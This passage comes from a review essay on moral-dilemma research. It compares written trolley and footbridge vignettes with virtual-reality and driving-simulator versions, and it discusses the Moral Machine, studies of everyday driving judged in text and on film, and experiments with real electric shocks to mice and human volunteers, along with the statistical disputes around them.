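Navarrete and Patil made different comparisons, so their results can both be true, although researchers often present them as contradictory. Navarrete compared people who all experienced the same virtual scene and found that higher arousal went with fewer utilitarian choices. Patil compared a simulation with text and found that arousal and utilitarian choices were both higher in the simulation. Both patterns would appear if a simulation raised everyone's arousal and made most people more willing to sacrifice one person, while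 the few who were most upset refused.

Comparisons within a single format are a more useful test of the theory, and their results are mixed. Francis and colleagues found no significant relation between heart rate and pushing in either 2016 study, but the headset groups had only 20 and 30 people. Skulmowski and colleagues manipulated arousal by playing harsh, dissonant music to some of their students. The music enlarged the students' pupils, a sign of arousal, but they sacrificed the single person in 95% of cases with the music and 96% without it. Because nearly everyone made the same choice even without the music, arousal had little room to change the result.

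These results count against the prediction that a more upsetting presentation leads to more refusals. People may still feel a specific aversion to pushing that is outweighed by something else about the virtual scene.

### Possible explanations

Patil and Francis both favor an explanation based on a theory by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, in which emotion plays a part in both kinds of response. One process assigns a value to the act itself, based on past experience that pushing people usually ends badly, and another assigns a value to the expected outcome. People reading a vignette learn little about the five workers beyond their number, but participants wearing a headset can see them standing on the track, so the workers' deaths should weigh more heavily against the badness of pushing.

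Terbeck's participants gave reasons that fit this explanation, since those in the headset talked more about the people involved. Pan and Slater's 2011 pilot study also gives it some support. Participants could save five visitors to an art gallery from a gunman by moving a lift, which put one other person in danger. In the condition that required action, 89% moved the lift when the scene surrounded them in a projection room, compared with 67% at a desktop screen. But the virtual-reality study had only 36 participants, spread over several conditions, so this difference may amount to two or three people.

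The more direct tests went against the explanation. Maćkiewicz and colleagues made the workers' deaths less visible in one study, and about half of the participants still pushed. In a second study, with 36 people, they made the deaths more visible and louder, and the share who pushed did not change significantly. Participants who used the robotic arm saw only text and no victims, but they still carried out more sacrifices than the keyboard group approved. The shouting did not cause the 2016 results either, because only 7% of those who pushed in the first study and 17% in the second did so after it began.

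The vividness of virtual reality should also increase concern for both the man on the bridge and the five people on the track. The man is closest to the participant, so it isn't obvious why a headset would increase concern for the five more than for him.

Asking people what they would do instead of what they find acceptable can't explain the 2016 results, since readers were just as unwilling to say they would push. But the vividness of the victims couldn't explain the results with the robotic arm, so in 2017 Francis and colleagues also drew on Tassy's suggestion that people judge as outsiders but act with themselves in mind. Terbeck's interviews fit this idea badly, since readers talked more about consequences for themselves than people in virtual reality did.

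Participants might also push simply because they are holding a joystick and expect to use it. Francis and colleagues tested part of this idea by having 40 students answer written dilemmas with a joystick or a keyboard, and the device made no difference to their answers. Navarrete's experiment gives stronger evidence against the idea in the switch case. When saving the five required leaving the lever alone, 88.5% of participants did so, so people in virtual reality don't just use whatever control they are given.

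None of these experiments included an equivalent footbridge scenario in which pushing would make things worse, and several details of the procedure encouraged pushing. The 2016 participants had just practiced pushing a virtual object in the control task. Visitors who met the silicone figure were told they could reach out to interact with the person in front of them. The voice in the scene said "if you want to save the people you could push the large person", whereas the written version also stated that the stranger would die. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that this wording could direct attention to saving, but argue that the killing is obvious to anyone watching the scene. A control group that read the voice's exact words on paper would show how much the wording matters.

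**Time limits.** In the 2016 and 2017 experiments, readers had the same 10 or 8 seconds to answer as the people who acted in the virtual scene. The two groups spent the time before that differently. In 2016, people in the headset waited on the bridge for almost a minute, while readers went through the text at their own pace. According to dual-process theory, less time to think should produce fewer utilitarian responses, so time pressure would be an odd explanation for more of them. However, some of Terbeck's participants said they had pushed on impulse, which suggests that time pressure may add errors in both directions.

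People used to shooting animated enemies in video games might push an animated man without thinking of it as a moral choice. Francis and colleagues reject this explanation because the time participants spent on video games didn't significantly predict whether they pushed. But that result doesn't rule the explanation out. In the 2017 experiments, the four correlations between gaming and utilitarian actions, two from each sample, were all positive, between 0.25 and 0.38. With only 20 and 25 participants, real correlations of that size would usually miss statistical significance. Gaming time is also an imperfect test because people who never play video games can still recognize that a scene looks like one.

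Participants in virtual reality and readers of a vignette both know that nobody gets hurt, but this can affect their responses differently. A reader who answers "Would you do it?" makes a claim about what they would do in a real situation and what kind of person they are. Someone in a headset can push the man just to see what happens, without making any such claim. The higher rate of pushing in virtual reality might then reflect how little is at stake in a simulation, and the 10% who say on paper that they would push could be closer to the share of people who would push on a real footbridge.

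These experiments can't test whether people would make the same choices in real life, because nobody was in danger in any of the conditions. A rise in heart rate shows that participants were excited, but it doesn't show that they believed the victims were real, since people's hearts also race during horror films. Half of Terbeck's participants in virtual reality said they would make the same decision in real life, compared with 57% of those who read the dilemmas, and the difference was not significant. A test would need participants who believe the harm is real, as in an experiment in which people decided whether live mice would get an electric shock.

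No single explanation accounts for all the results. The most direct evidence is against the explanation that the victims are vivid. The prompts to push and the lack of real victims are still plausible explanations, partly because hardly any studies have varied them.

### From simulated action to behavior

In the title of their 2016 paper, Francis and colleagues asked whether virtual reality marks a transition from moral judgment to moral action. They wrote that moral action may be a separate construct from moral judgment and that virtual reality offers "greater ecological validity", meaning a closer match with situations outside the laboratory. In 2017 they mostly used "simulated moral action" instead of "moral action". They said they had not aimed to predict real-life behavior and recommended that other researchers test whether these measures predict it. On this more cautious reading, their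 results show a gap between written judgments and simulated actions, but not which is closer to real-life behavior.

In 2012, Navarrete and colleagues similarly described virtual reality as an intermediate step, because real actions have legal, physical and long-term emotional consequences that simulated ones lack.

In a 2025 review of 26 empirical and 3 conceptual papers, many of them on driving, Pucci and Gagliardi conclude that virtual reality improves ecological validity by "capturing actual moral behavior rather than mere verbal judgments". The experiments don't support that wording, since they all measured simulated actions.

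The review also describes a general trend toward more utilitarian choices in virtual reality than in text, citing six studies of classic dilemmas. But by its own account, Navarrete's results were comparable to those of earlier surveys, and the studies by Skulmowski, Kissel, and Richesin and colleagues (2022) compared virtual conditions with one another, not with a written one. That leaves only Patil's study and Pan and Slater's small pilot to support the trend. The evidence for the footbridge case is better because those experiments included a written condition.

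Pucci and Gagliardi's advice on method is sounder. Studies have used desktop screens, projection rooms and headsets, with different characters, controls and instructions, so it is hard to tell which feature caused a difference between two studies. The reviewers recommend shared protocols, a shared set of tested scenes and full reporting of technical details. They also note that few researchers have checked whether participants were trying to look good. Skulmowski and colleagues did, in trials where students had to choose between hitting a man and hitting a woman. Students who tended to give socially desirable answers sacrificed the man slightly more often (a correlation of 0.25), so people seem to care about making a good impression in virtual reality too.

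The philosopher Erick Ramirez doubts that the existing simulations are realistic enough to have ecological validity. Participants in the Navarrete, Patil and Francis experiments found themselves beside a railway with no explanation. Patil's participants floated above the tracks and went through eight dilemmas in quick succession. In the Francis scene, a disembodied voice gave participants the idea of pushing the man. Ramirez argues that people who notice such things will treat the situation as artificial and adjust their moral expectations accordingly.

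Better graphics and a better story could fix some of this, but Ramirez and LaBarge (2018) argue that realism creates an ethical problem. Under their "equivalence principle", if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to put them through a simulation they experience as real. A footbridge scene convincing enough to show what people would really do could leave them feeling that they had killed a man.

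## Traffic scenes in text, video and driving simulators

The makers of a self-driving car may have to decide in advance whom it should hit when it can't avoid a crash. Some researchers collected millions of moral judgments from the public through a website to help inform these decisions. Others had people drive a simulated car toward the same kinds of victims, and these drivers mostly spared the groups that visitors to the website had spared. In 2026, however, researchers compared written and filmed stories about everyday driving and found that the format changed which details affected people's judgments.

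### The Moral Machine

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose how a self-driving car with failed brakes should crash. Two drawings showed who would die if the car stayed on course and who would die if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 such choices. In an example from Awad, Dsouza and colleagues' *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors were deciding what a machine should do to other people, so their answers are closer to moral judgments than to stated choices.

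The website gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenes varied nine features:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer lives
- young or elderly
- women or men
- physically fit or less fit
- high or low social status
- crossing legally or jaywalking
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over the other features. For age, the difference was 49 percentage points. Since one side always died, visitors must have spared the younger side about three times out of four. They also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for women and for pedestrians were weaker. Almost half a million visitors filled in a survey, and no preference reversed with their age, gender, income,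 education, politics or religion.

Awad and colleagues wanted policymakers to know these preferences but not necessarily to follow them. In 2017, a German ethics commission had proposed that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. That rule conflicts with visitors' strong preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that adopted it would have to explain it to the public when a car killed a child. Other researchers went further and built decision systems from the Moral Machine data.

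### Choices that people make only when forced

Visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't answer that a car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this affected people's answers, using 2,352 participants in the United States and Britain. Half of them had to choose, for example, between cars that kill men to save women and cars that kill women to save men. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, with 87.7% choosing to save women. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% of them did. About 80% of this group wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. The number of lives was the only feature for which equal treatment wasn't the most common answer.

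Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but they wouldn't show that people want cars to discriminate by race.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's first study mentioned killing and the third didn't, although it could equally have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study, where the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it (92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status). But Awad and colleagues pointed out that for half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage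 points lower than in the first study.

They also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After the 13 choices, visitors could set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who used the sliders, equal treatment was the most common position for sex, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and swerving versus staying on course. It was also the most common position for social status, even though the same people had favored high-status characters in their choices. They still clearly preferred to save the young.

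The two sides therefore agree about sex and status more than the exchange suggests, and their main disagreement is about age. The slider data aren't a clean test of that disagreement, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own forced choices, and people often adjust too little from a starting point. In a second analysis, Awad and colleagues excluded users who left a given slider alone, but those who moved it may still have moved it too little.

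Bigman and Gray also asked for a general policy, while the Moral Machine presented one crash at a time. Someone can want the law to ignore age and still save the child when a particular child and a particular 80-year-old are in front of the car. Both answers may be sincere, but a programmer who had only one of them would write a different rule depending on which it was.

The option "treat them equally" also leaves open where a car should steer. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people who choose this option want the car to be impartial, meaning that victims' personal characteristics should not influence its decision. The researchers offered participants three rules for an impartial car: choose at random, alternate between victims, or stay on course. Participants found staying on course the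 most attractive, although earlier critics of the Moral Machine had mostly proposed random choice.

### Driving toward the victims

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues ran an early driving experiment of this kind for *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017). Each of 105 participants wore a headset and sat at the wheel of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane, and participants used the arrow keys to choose a lane. There were 17 obstacles, including objects, animals, people and groups. The researchers wanted to know whether a single number for each obstacle, its "value of life", could predict these choices. Leaving out small corrections for the starting lane and for a general preference for left or right, their model was:

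probability of driving into the left obstacle = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of right obstacle − value of left obstacle))

When the two obstacles have equal values, the probability of hitting the one on the left is 50%, and it rises as the one on the right becomes more valuable. The boy had a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12. With this difference of 0.64, a driver who has to hit one of them has a 65% chance of hitting the man.

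When participants had four seconds to decide, the model predicted 91.6% of their choices. A simpler model that gave every single human the same value predicted 91.2%, so most of the accuracy comes from people's willingness to hit objects before animals and animals before humans. The researchers excluded three participants who contradicted the model in more than half of their trials, which makes the fit look slightly better than it was.

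When participants had only one second to decide, their accuracy fell to about 81%. In trials with an empty lane, they drove into the only obstacle 12.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% when they had four seconds. Nobody would do this on purpose, so a fair number of the fast choices must have been slips. In *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a simulator study of 31 undergraduates, more time to take in the scene also led to more utilitarian choices.

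In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) tested how numbers, age and self-sacrifice affected the choices of 189 people in a similar virtual car. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other, at most 12 of the 189 drove into the larger group. Participants usually spared children over adults and adults over the elderly. They also usually spared a child over a kneeling adult of the same height, so height can't explain the preference for children.

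Having to drive onto a sidewalk and hit one person there to spare a group on the road made surprisingly little difference to participants' choices, although they did so more consistently for groups of three or more than for two. In other trials, participants could avoid a group only by driving into a chasm. About half did this even for the smallest group, and the others became more willing as the group grew. In the best-fitting model, participants generally switched to self-sacrifice at a group size between four and five.

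Faulhaber and colleagues describe these results as people's behavior, but the actions were simulated. This matters most for the self-sacrifice result, because driving into a virtual chasm does not harm the driver. Some participants also thought the car was too slow to kill anyone at 36 km/h, so they may have seen driving into the group as a way to stop with only injuries. Some people left the experiment because they were uncomfortable hitting virtual humans, so the results exclude some of the most reluctant drivers.

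Neither experiment had a written condition. Their results resemble the Moral Machine's for numbers and age, but the simulators also forced a choice, which weakens the similarity as evidence. Participants couldn't brake, and a driver who wanted to ignore age could only stay in the lane or pick a lane arbitrarily. Bigman and Gray's objection to the Moral Machine therefore applies to the simulators too, because making a two-option scene more vivid doesn't reveal whether people wanted a third option.

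### The same crash in words and in pictures

*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) compared the formats directly. In the first experiment, 85 people each made 20 choices in a three-dimensional street scene and 20 in a version that replaced the scene with words and simple markers on a gray background. About half did both in a headset, with roughly four seconds per choice. The others did both on an ordinary screen, with a still scene and unlimited time, so there was no separate video condition. In the second experiment, 93 people did both versions in a headset, with either about four seconds or less than two per choice.

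In every format, participants chose which of two obstacles to spare. Across all conditions, they spared children in about 90% of cases, women in about 60% and elderly people in about 10%. Switching from words to pictures made no clear difference to how often they spared women or children.

In the second experiment, participants were considerably more likely to spare elderly people in the street scene than in the text, by 4.6 on the log-odds scale (95% credible interval 3.0 to 6.3). The first experiment found a difference in the same direction, but its estimate of 1.8 was too uncertain to be conclusive. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word "elderly" reduces a person to their age, while a picture shows the whole person. But some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly figures from other adults in the scene, so participants may have spared more elderly people because they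 mistook them for younger ones.

The researchers conclude that text and virtual reality measure much the same thing. There is good evidence that factors have similar effects in both versions of the scene, at least for sex and youth. The evidence comparing a headset with an ordinary screen is weaker. The estimated effect on the treatment of the elderly was 2.0, with an interval from −0.9 to 5.0, so the data are compatible with a large difference. The text version also differed from an ordinary vignette because participants saw it in the same session as the street scene and may have carried their choices over from one to the other.

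Traffic dilemmas differ from the footbridge experiments in headsets, where far more people pushed than had approved on paper, perhaps because the car is going to hit someone whatever the driver does, and choosing a lane feels much the same in both formats. Pushing a man is a separate act, and a headset can change how that act feels or how seriously people take it.

These results concern groups, but *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?* (Pradhan, Jeong and Ross, 2019) compared what individual drivers did with what they later called right. Sixteen people drove a full-size car in front of projection screens for more than ten minutes without incident. Then a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus and into their lane, and their brakes failed. They could swerve left into the bus, swerve right into barriers, or hit the truck. Afterwards they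 watched a video of the scene and named the most ethical response.

In the interview, 11 of the 16 chose a response that spared the bus, but only 7 had spared it while driving. In so small a group, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The published totals imply that 5 of the 11 who favored sparing the bus had done so, compared with 2 of the 5 who favored another response, which is almost no relation (odds ratio 1.25). Half of the drivers had acted in line with their own interview answer, about as many as would be expected if the answers had been shuffled among them.

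Sixteen participants are too few to show that moral judgments fail to predict driving. None of them described the crash as an ethical choice, and Pradhan and colleagues doubt that all of them noticed the bus. A driver who swerves away from a truck by reflex hasn't rejected any moral view. But real crashes are often that sudden, and drivers in them may have no time to act on their moral judgments.

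### Everyday driving in text and on film

Most driving involves no choice about who dies, so Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, studied how people judge ordinary drivers. Their stories varied in the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed a traffic rule, and whether there was a collision.

In one story, a caring or abusive mother is rushing her child to school. At a yellow light she either stops or speeds up, and then either arrives on time or has a minor accident that makes the child miss school. In the other story, a man who has been kind or cruel to a stray dog takes a cat to the vet, and either obeys or ignores a stop sign.

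The participants in Study 1 were 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories, and the others watched computer-animated videos based on them. Each ethicist judged one version of each story, rating from 1 to 10 how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was. The table shows how much each feature raised the average rating.

| Change in the story | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
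| Keeping the traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Character affected viewers' ratings more than three times as much as readers' ratings. Outcomes had a considerable effect on readers but no detectable effect on viewers. Following the rule raised ratings among viewers but lowered them among readers. The ethicists' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference, so even those who said they cared most about consequences were not especially sensitive to the collision.

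The average rating was similar in the two formats, at about 4.5 for text and 4.1 for video, but the averages hide differences in how the factors affected ratings. These differences, shown in the table, could reverse the ranking of two drivers. Suppose a caring mother stops at the light but still has a minor collision, while an abusive mother speeds through and arrives safely. If the three effects simply add up, readers would give the caring mother about 3.3 and the abusive mother about 5.6, while viewers would give them about 6.7 and 1.5. Nobody rated exactly this comparison, and the effects may not add up so neatly in real ratings.

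Both groups answered the same questions about someone else's conduct, and nobody in the study acted, so the shift can't come from a gap between judgment and action. Cecchini and colleagues compared moral judgments on paper with those in a more realistic format, a comparison the footbridge experiments had left out. They found that the format can change judgments by itself.

How far to trust the results depends partly on who was in each group. Cecchini and colleagues call the study a quasi-experiment, which usually means that participants weren't randomly assigned to conditions. They also write that they did assign participants at random, so the label may only mean that they didn't randomly sample them from a wider population. Either way, existing differences between the groups seem an unlikely explanation for the results, because the ethicists who read the text would have to be unusually favorable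 toward drivers who break rules.

The researchers excluded 339 of the 796 participants, mostly for leaving too much of the survey unanswered or giving answers that hardly varied. Some people whose answers hardly varied may have sincerely thought that the details made little difference, and excluding them would make the effects look larger. But the researchers kept similar shares of the text group (56%) and the video group (59%), and exclusions of this kind wouldn't easily turn a positive effect into a negative one.

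A bigger problem is that the videos open with striking scenes of a parent abusing a child or a man being violent toward a dog, which Cecchini and colleagues suggest may have led viewers to overlook the minor collision that followed. Seeing someone speed up at a light may also make the violation more obvious than reading about it does. The study therefore compares only these videos with these texts. To find out whether film itself changes how much a driver's character affects people's judgments, researchers would need to ask viewers and readers how cruel the driver seemed, how serious the violation was and how bad the accident was, and then adjust the materials until the two groups' answers matched.

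*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, gives the best reason to doubt the reversal for traffic rules. In it, 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy read nearly identical stories, and keeping the rule raised their ratings by 2.73 points. The effect of keeping the rule thus differed by about 4.1 points between the 2025 and 2026 readers, more than the 3.0-point difference between readers and viewers in 2026. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for the reversal. Perhaps the 2026 readers saw running a stop sign as a minor breach of convention, but that would explain indifference better than a preference for the driver who ran it.

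The story about the cat had also worked poorly in 2025, when the details of the driver's conduct explained very little of the variation in ratings. Pflanzer and colleagues dropped it from their follow-up analyses, but the 2026 results combine both stories. The findings for character and outcomes seem more reliable than the reversal, though the 2025 readers' results for both fell between those of the 2026 readers and viewers. For example, collisions lowered the 2025 readers' ratings by 1.08 points. Some of the gap between text and video may therefore reflect an unusual group of readers.

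In Study 2, 146 students without training in moral philosophy watched 15 clips projected all around them. The clips came from five stories, including one about a driver who must yield to an ambulance. Good character raised the students' personal ratings by 3.27 points, keeping the rules by 0.88 and avoiding a bad outcome by 0.73. Character was again the strongest influence, but outcomes now mattered too. No students read the stories, so Study 2 can't show whether the projections changed their judgments. Cecchini and colleagues find it encouraging that results fit their theory better as the scenes become more realistic, but Study 2 also differed from Study 1 in its participants, most of its stories and the number of scenes per person, any of which could explain why outcomes mattered again.

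Cecchini and colleagues' results also suggest that realistic formats don't always make people more utilitarian. In Study 1, video made the ethicists less sensitive to outcomes and more sensitive to the driver's character. Sütfeld and colleagues' street scenes left most preferences unchanged, probably because their text and pictures both conveyed only who was standing in each lane. Cecchini's stories contained several facts, and film made some of them harder to ignore than others. If this explanation is right, whether people judge a vignette and its realistic version alike depends less on how immersive the realistic version is than on whether both make the same details stand out.

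## Choices with real harm or loss to others

People who push a man off a virtual footbridge or steer a simulated car into a pedestrian know that nobody will get hurt. In a few experiments, researchers have instead let participants decide who would receive a painful electric shock, or who would lose food or money. The first experiment with shocks, in 2018, found no detectable link between people's answers to written dilemmas and what they did in the laboratory. Critics then showed that its data were too sparse to rule out a link. Larger studies have since found a link, although it isn't strong.

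### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), 208 students first completed an online questionnaire containing ten sacrificial dilemmas. For each dilemma, they rated on a five-point scale how morally appropriate it would be to carry out the sacrifice and, separately, to refuse. They also filled in scales for traits that other researchers had linked to such answers, including psychopathic traits, empathy and enjoyment of hard thinking.

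One to two weeks later, the students came to the laboratory one at a time. Fifteen did not come and one withdrew on seeing the equipment, which left 192. An experimenter told each student that they would have to make a real ethical decision and could leave at any point with full course credit. Many students would know of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people followed orders to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks, so the experimenter added that this study was not about obedience.

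Inside, the student saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out. The student could press a button to send the current to the single mouse instead. The timer then started. The machine never delivered a shock, and a second experimenter told the student so right afterwards.

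Another 83 students rated the ten dilemmas and then only read a paragraph describing the same cages, timer and button, which ended with the question "Would you press the button?" Their answers were hypothetical, unlike the choices of the students in the laboratory who believed the shocks were real.

Of the students who read the paragraph, 34% said they would leave the button alone, the deontological response, compared with 16% who left it alone in the laboratory. As in the footbridge experiments with headsets, fewer people refused in the more realistic version, contrary to what dual-process theory would predict. Hesitation can't explain why so many pressed the button, because students who froze for 20 seconds would have counted as deontological.

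Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted answers to the written mouse dilemma. Each extra point of average approval for the sacrifices multiplied the odds of a utilitarian answer by 2.14. In the laboratory the odds ratio was 1.35, not significantly different from 1 (p = .41). None of the traits significantly predicted the students' decisions there either. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research with hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior".

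The ratings did predict how students experienced the decision. For each extra point of approval on paper, students reported about 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort on seven-point scales, and those who pressed the button did so about 1.4 seconds sooner. A possible explanation is that 84% of the students pressed, so a student who found such sacrifices barely acceptable and one who found them obviously right could both press and differ only in how easily they did it.

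It is less clear how many students believed the mice were in danger. Only 12 said they had been completely certain that no shock would come, and average discomfort was high, at 5.3 out of 7. But students reported having been, on average, 55% sure there would be no shock. They gave this figure after the timer ran out with no shock, so hindsight may have inflated it. Excluding the most skeptical students didn't change the results. Doubt would also apply to both cages, so it lowers the stakes without changing which option does less harm.

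The two groups also differed in timing. Readers answered the mouse question straight after the ten dilemmas, when they could still remember their answers and might have wanted to be consistent. The other students made their decision at least a week later. Part of the drop in the odds ratio from 2.14 to 1.35 could therefore come from the delay. A third group that read the mouse dilemma a week or two after the questionnaire would have shown how much.

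### The dispute over the data

Bostyn and colleagues found a significant association in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that this doesn't establish a difference between the groups. They combined the data, tested for a difference directly, and found no significant one (p = .32). Across the combined data, the odds of a utilitarian choice were 1.68 times as high for each additional point of approval.

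Both estimates are uncertain. The published figures imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.1 to 4.3 for the readers' odds ratio and 0.7 to 2.7 for the laboratory students'. So the link between written judgments and behavior could have been as strong as the link between two sets of written answers, or it could have been absent. Only about 30 of the 192 students did not press the button, which made it hard to find out what distinguished them.

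Evans and Brandt suggested that their study may have been too small to find a difference between the groups, since it had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Their other reading was that moral preferences relate similarly to real and imagined choices. They considered the evidence for this moderate, based on a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses. It favored no difference by 3.47 to 1.

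In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the first reading but warned against the second. They imagined a company that tests a useless cancer drug in a large trial and then adds data from a few patients who received radiotherapy. The combined data might show that the treatments work overall and don't differ significantly from each other, but nobody should conclude that the drug works.

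Bostyn and Roets's warning is fair, but two of their other arguments are weaker. They calculated a Bayes factor of 5.11 for the hypothesis that written judgments predict written choices better than real ones. They divided this by Evans and Brandt's Bayes factor of 3.47 for no difference, and concluded that their hypothesis was about 1.5 times as credible. But the 5.11 appears to compare their hypothesis with its opposite, that written judgments predict real choices better, while the 3.47 compares no difference with a difference in either direction. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show which hypothesis is more credible. Bostyn and Roets also estimated that the experiment had at least a 97% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.14 in the laboratory. Given the uncertainty in the actual estimate, the chance was probably only a little better than half.

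Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how the original analysis used the ratings. The students had rated both the sacrifice and the refusal, and a choice between two options should depend on how much more appealing one is than the other. A student who rates the sacrifice 4 should be more likely to choose it if they rate the refusal 1 than if they rate it 4. When Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, the difference predicted decisions in the laboratory with an odds ratio of 1.56, which narrowly missed significance on the usual two-sided test (p = .077). Their Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data favored neither a link nor its absence.

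Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction loses information, because people who find both options appropriate get the same score as people who find neither appropriate. Subtraction also assumes that the two ratings have equal spread and equal influence, but their spreads differed. The original analysis had already included both ratings as separate predictors. They added that it hardly mattered for their conclusion whether the true effect was zero or just small. The distinction does matter to anyone who wants to use written answers, since a small effect in 192 people may be useful in a survey of 100,000.

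Plunkett and Greene's broader complaint was that researchers were using trolley dilemmas for the wrong purpose. They think these dilemmas are most useful for the contrast between cases such as switch and footbridge, which can reveal competing processes within one person's mind. In their view, faulting the dilemmas for not predicting differences between people is like faulting an optical illusion for not measuring eyesight. If everyone approved of switching and disapproved of pushing, there would be no individual differences to predict, but the contrast would still need explaining. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) also defended research on hypothetical judgment.

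On this view, whether the same factors influence vignette judgments and real choices matters more than whether each person's judgments match their choices. The mouse experiment couldn't test whether the same factors influence both, because it had only one dilemma, which resembled the switch case. Some later experiments varied how direct the harmful act was.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, made the simpler objection that nobody in the experiment had judged whether shocking the single mouse was right. The students had given moral judgments about ten other situations, and then either said what they would do about the mice or made the choice in the laboratory. The experiment therefore compared stated choices with behavior. It can't show whether the students in the laboratory acted against their moral judgment of that choice, because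 some of them might have thought pressing the button was wrong and pressed it anyway.

Bostyn and colleagues had already considered a related worry, that most of the ten dilemmas involved more direct, personal harm than pressing a button. They found that the dilemma most like the mouse case didn't predict decisions any better than the others. The ten dilemmas also predicted the readers' answers despite the same mismatch.

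Bostyn, Dierckx and colleagues published a replication, *Hypothetical Judgment and Real-Life Decision-Making in Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2025). *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) describes the results of the work with mice as mixed, and cites the replication and Plunkett and Greene's commentary when it mentions criticism of that work. The original finding of no link is therefore a poor basis for a general claim about vignettes.

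### Shocks to human volunteers

In 2018, Bostyn and colleagues ruled out human victims because people would have to consent to the shocks, and a victim who has consented is no longer like the man on the side track. A larger team, including Bostyn and Gouwy, later accepted this drawback. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports their two studies, in which a total of 794 participants decided which of three people would receive a painful shock. The three were confederates working with the experimenters, but the shocks were real.

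Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered a series of written dilemmas, including a version of the trolley problem and one about whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout if the bomb would also hit a nearby kindergarten. Two weeks later, each participant entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them were about to receive a shock, and the participant could let that happen or have the third person shocked instead. To choose the third person, the participant had to approach them, make eye contact and press a button attached to their shoulder.

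Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. Because they had seen the consequences of their first decision, they now had much less reason for the doubts that many students had about the mice.

This time the written answers did predict what people did. The published abstract calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn describes the connection as "only very modest" and the written answers as a rough sketch of people's choices. Both descriptions imply that written answers help predict a person's choices, but with a lot of room for error.

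Some of that error would arise even if real consequences didn't change people's choices. People don't answer identically when they take the same moral questionnaire twice, and here two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the shocks. The written dilemmas also concerned deaths, while the real decision concerned brief pain. To isolate the effect of real consequences, researchers would need another group to read about the three volunteers after the same two weeks and say what they would do.

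The result doesn't necessarily contradict the mouse experiment. A modest positive link is within the range of 0.7 to 2.7 that was consistent with the mouse data, and 794 people provide far more information than 192. Participants may also think about the people in written dilemmas more as they think about human victims than as they think about mice, although Bostyn and colleagues argued in 2018 that the basic moral conflict is the same with animals.

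In the first of the two studies, some participants had to act close to the people they might harm, while others could redirect the shock from a distance (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version that reported on 438 participants). This made no significant difference to what people chose. The second study varied whether the potential victims were men or women, which had no significant effect either.

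The lack of a proximity effect doesn't show that proximity matters on paper but not in reality, because there are no readers' answers to the same shock dilemma for comparison. Readers might not have distinguished between its two versions either. Touching a button on someone's shoulder is a much milder act than shoving a man in front of a trolley, and the harm was small in both conditions, so the contrast between the switch and footbridge dilemmas might not carry over to this one.

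#### The second choice

When participants faced the dilemma again, about a third changed their choice, mostly to spread the harm more evenly. Someone who had let the pair receive the first shock might direct the second to the person who had escaped. Each option would hurt as many people as before, but some of them had already been shocked once.

Bostyn writes that a participant's first decision did not help predict the second. This can be true even if two-thirds of people repeated their choice, as long as one option was much more popular than the other. If 77% of people choose the popular option in each round, and each person's second choice is unrelated to the first, about 65% will make the same choice twice by chance.

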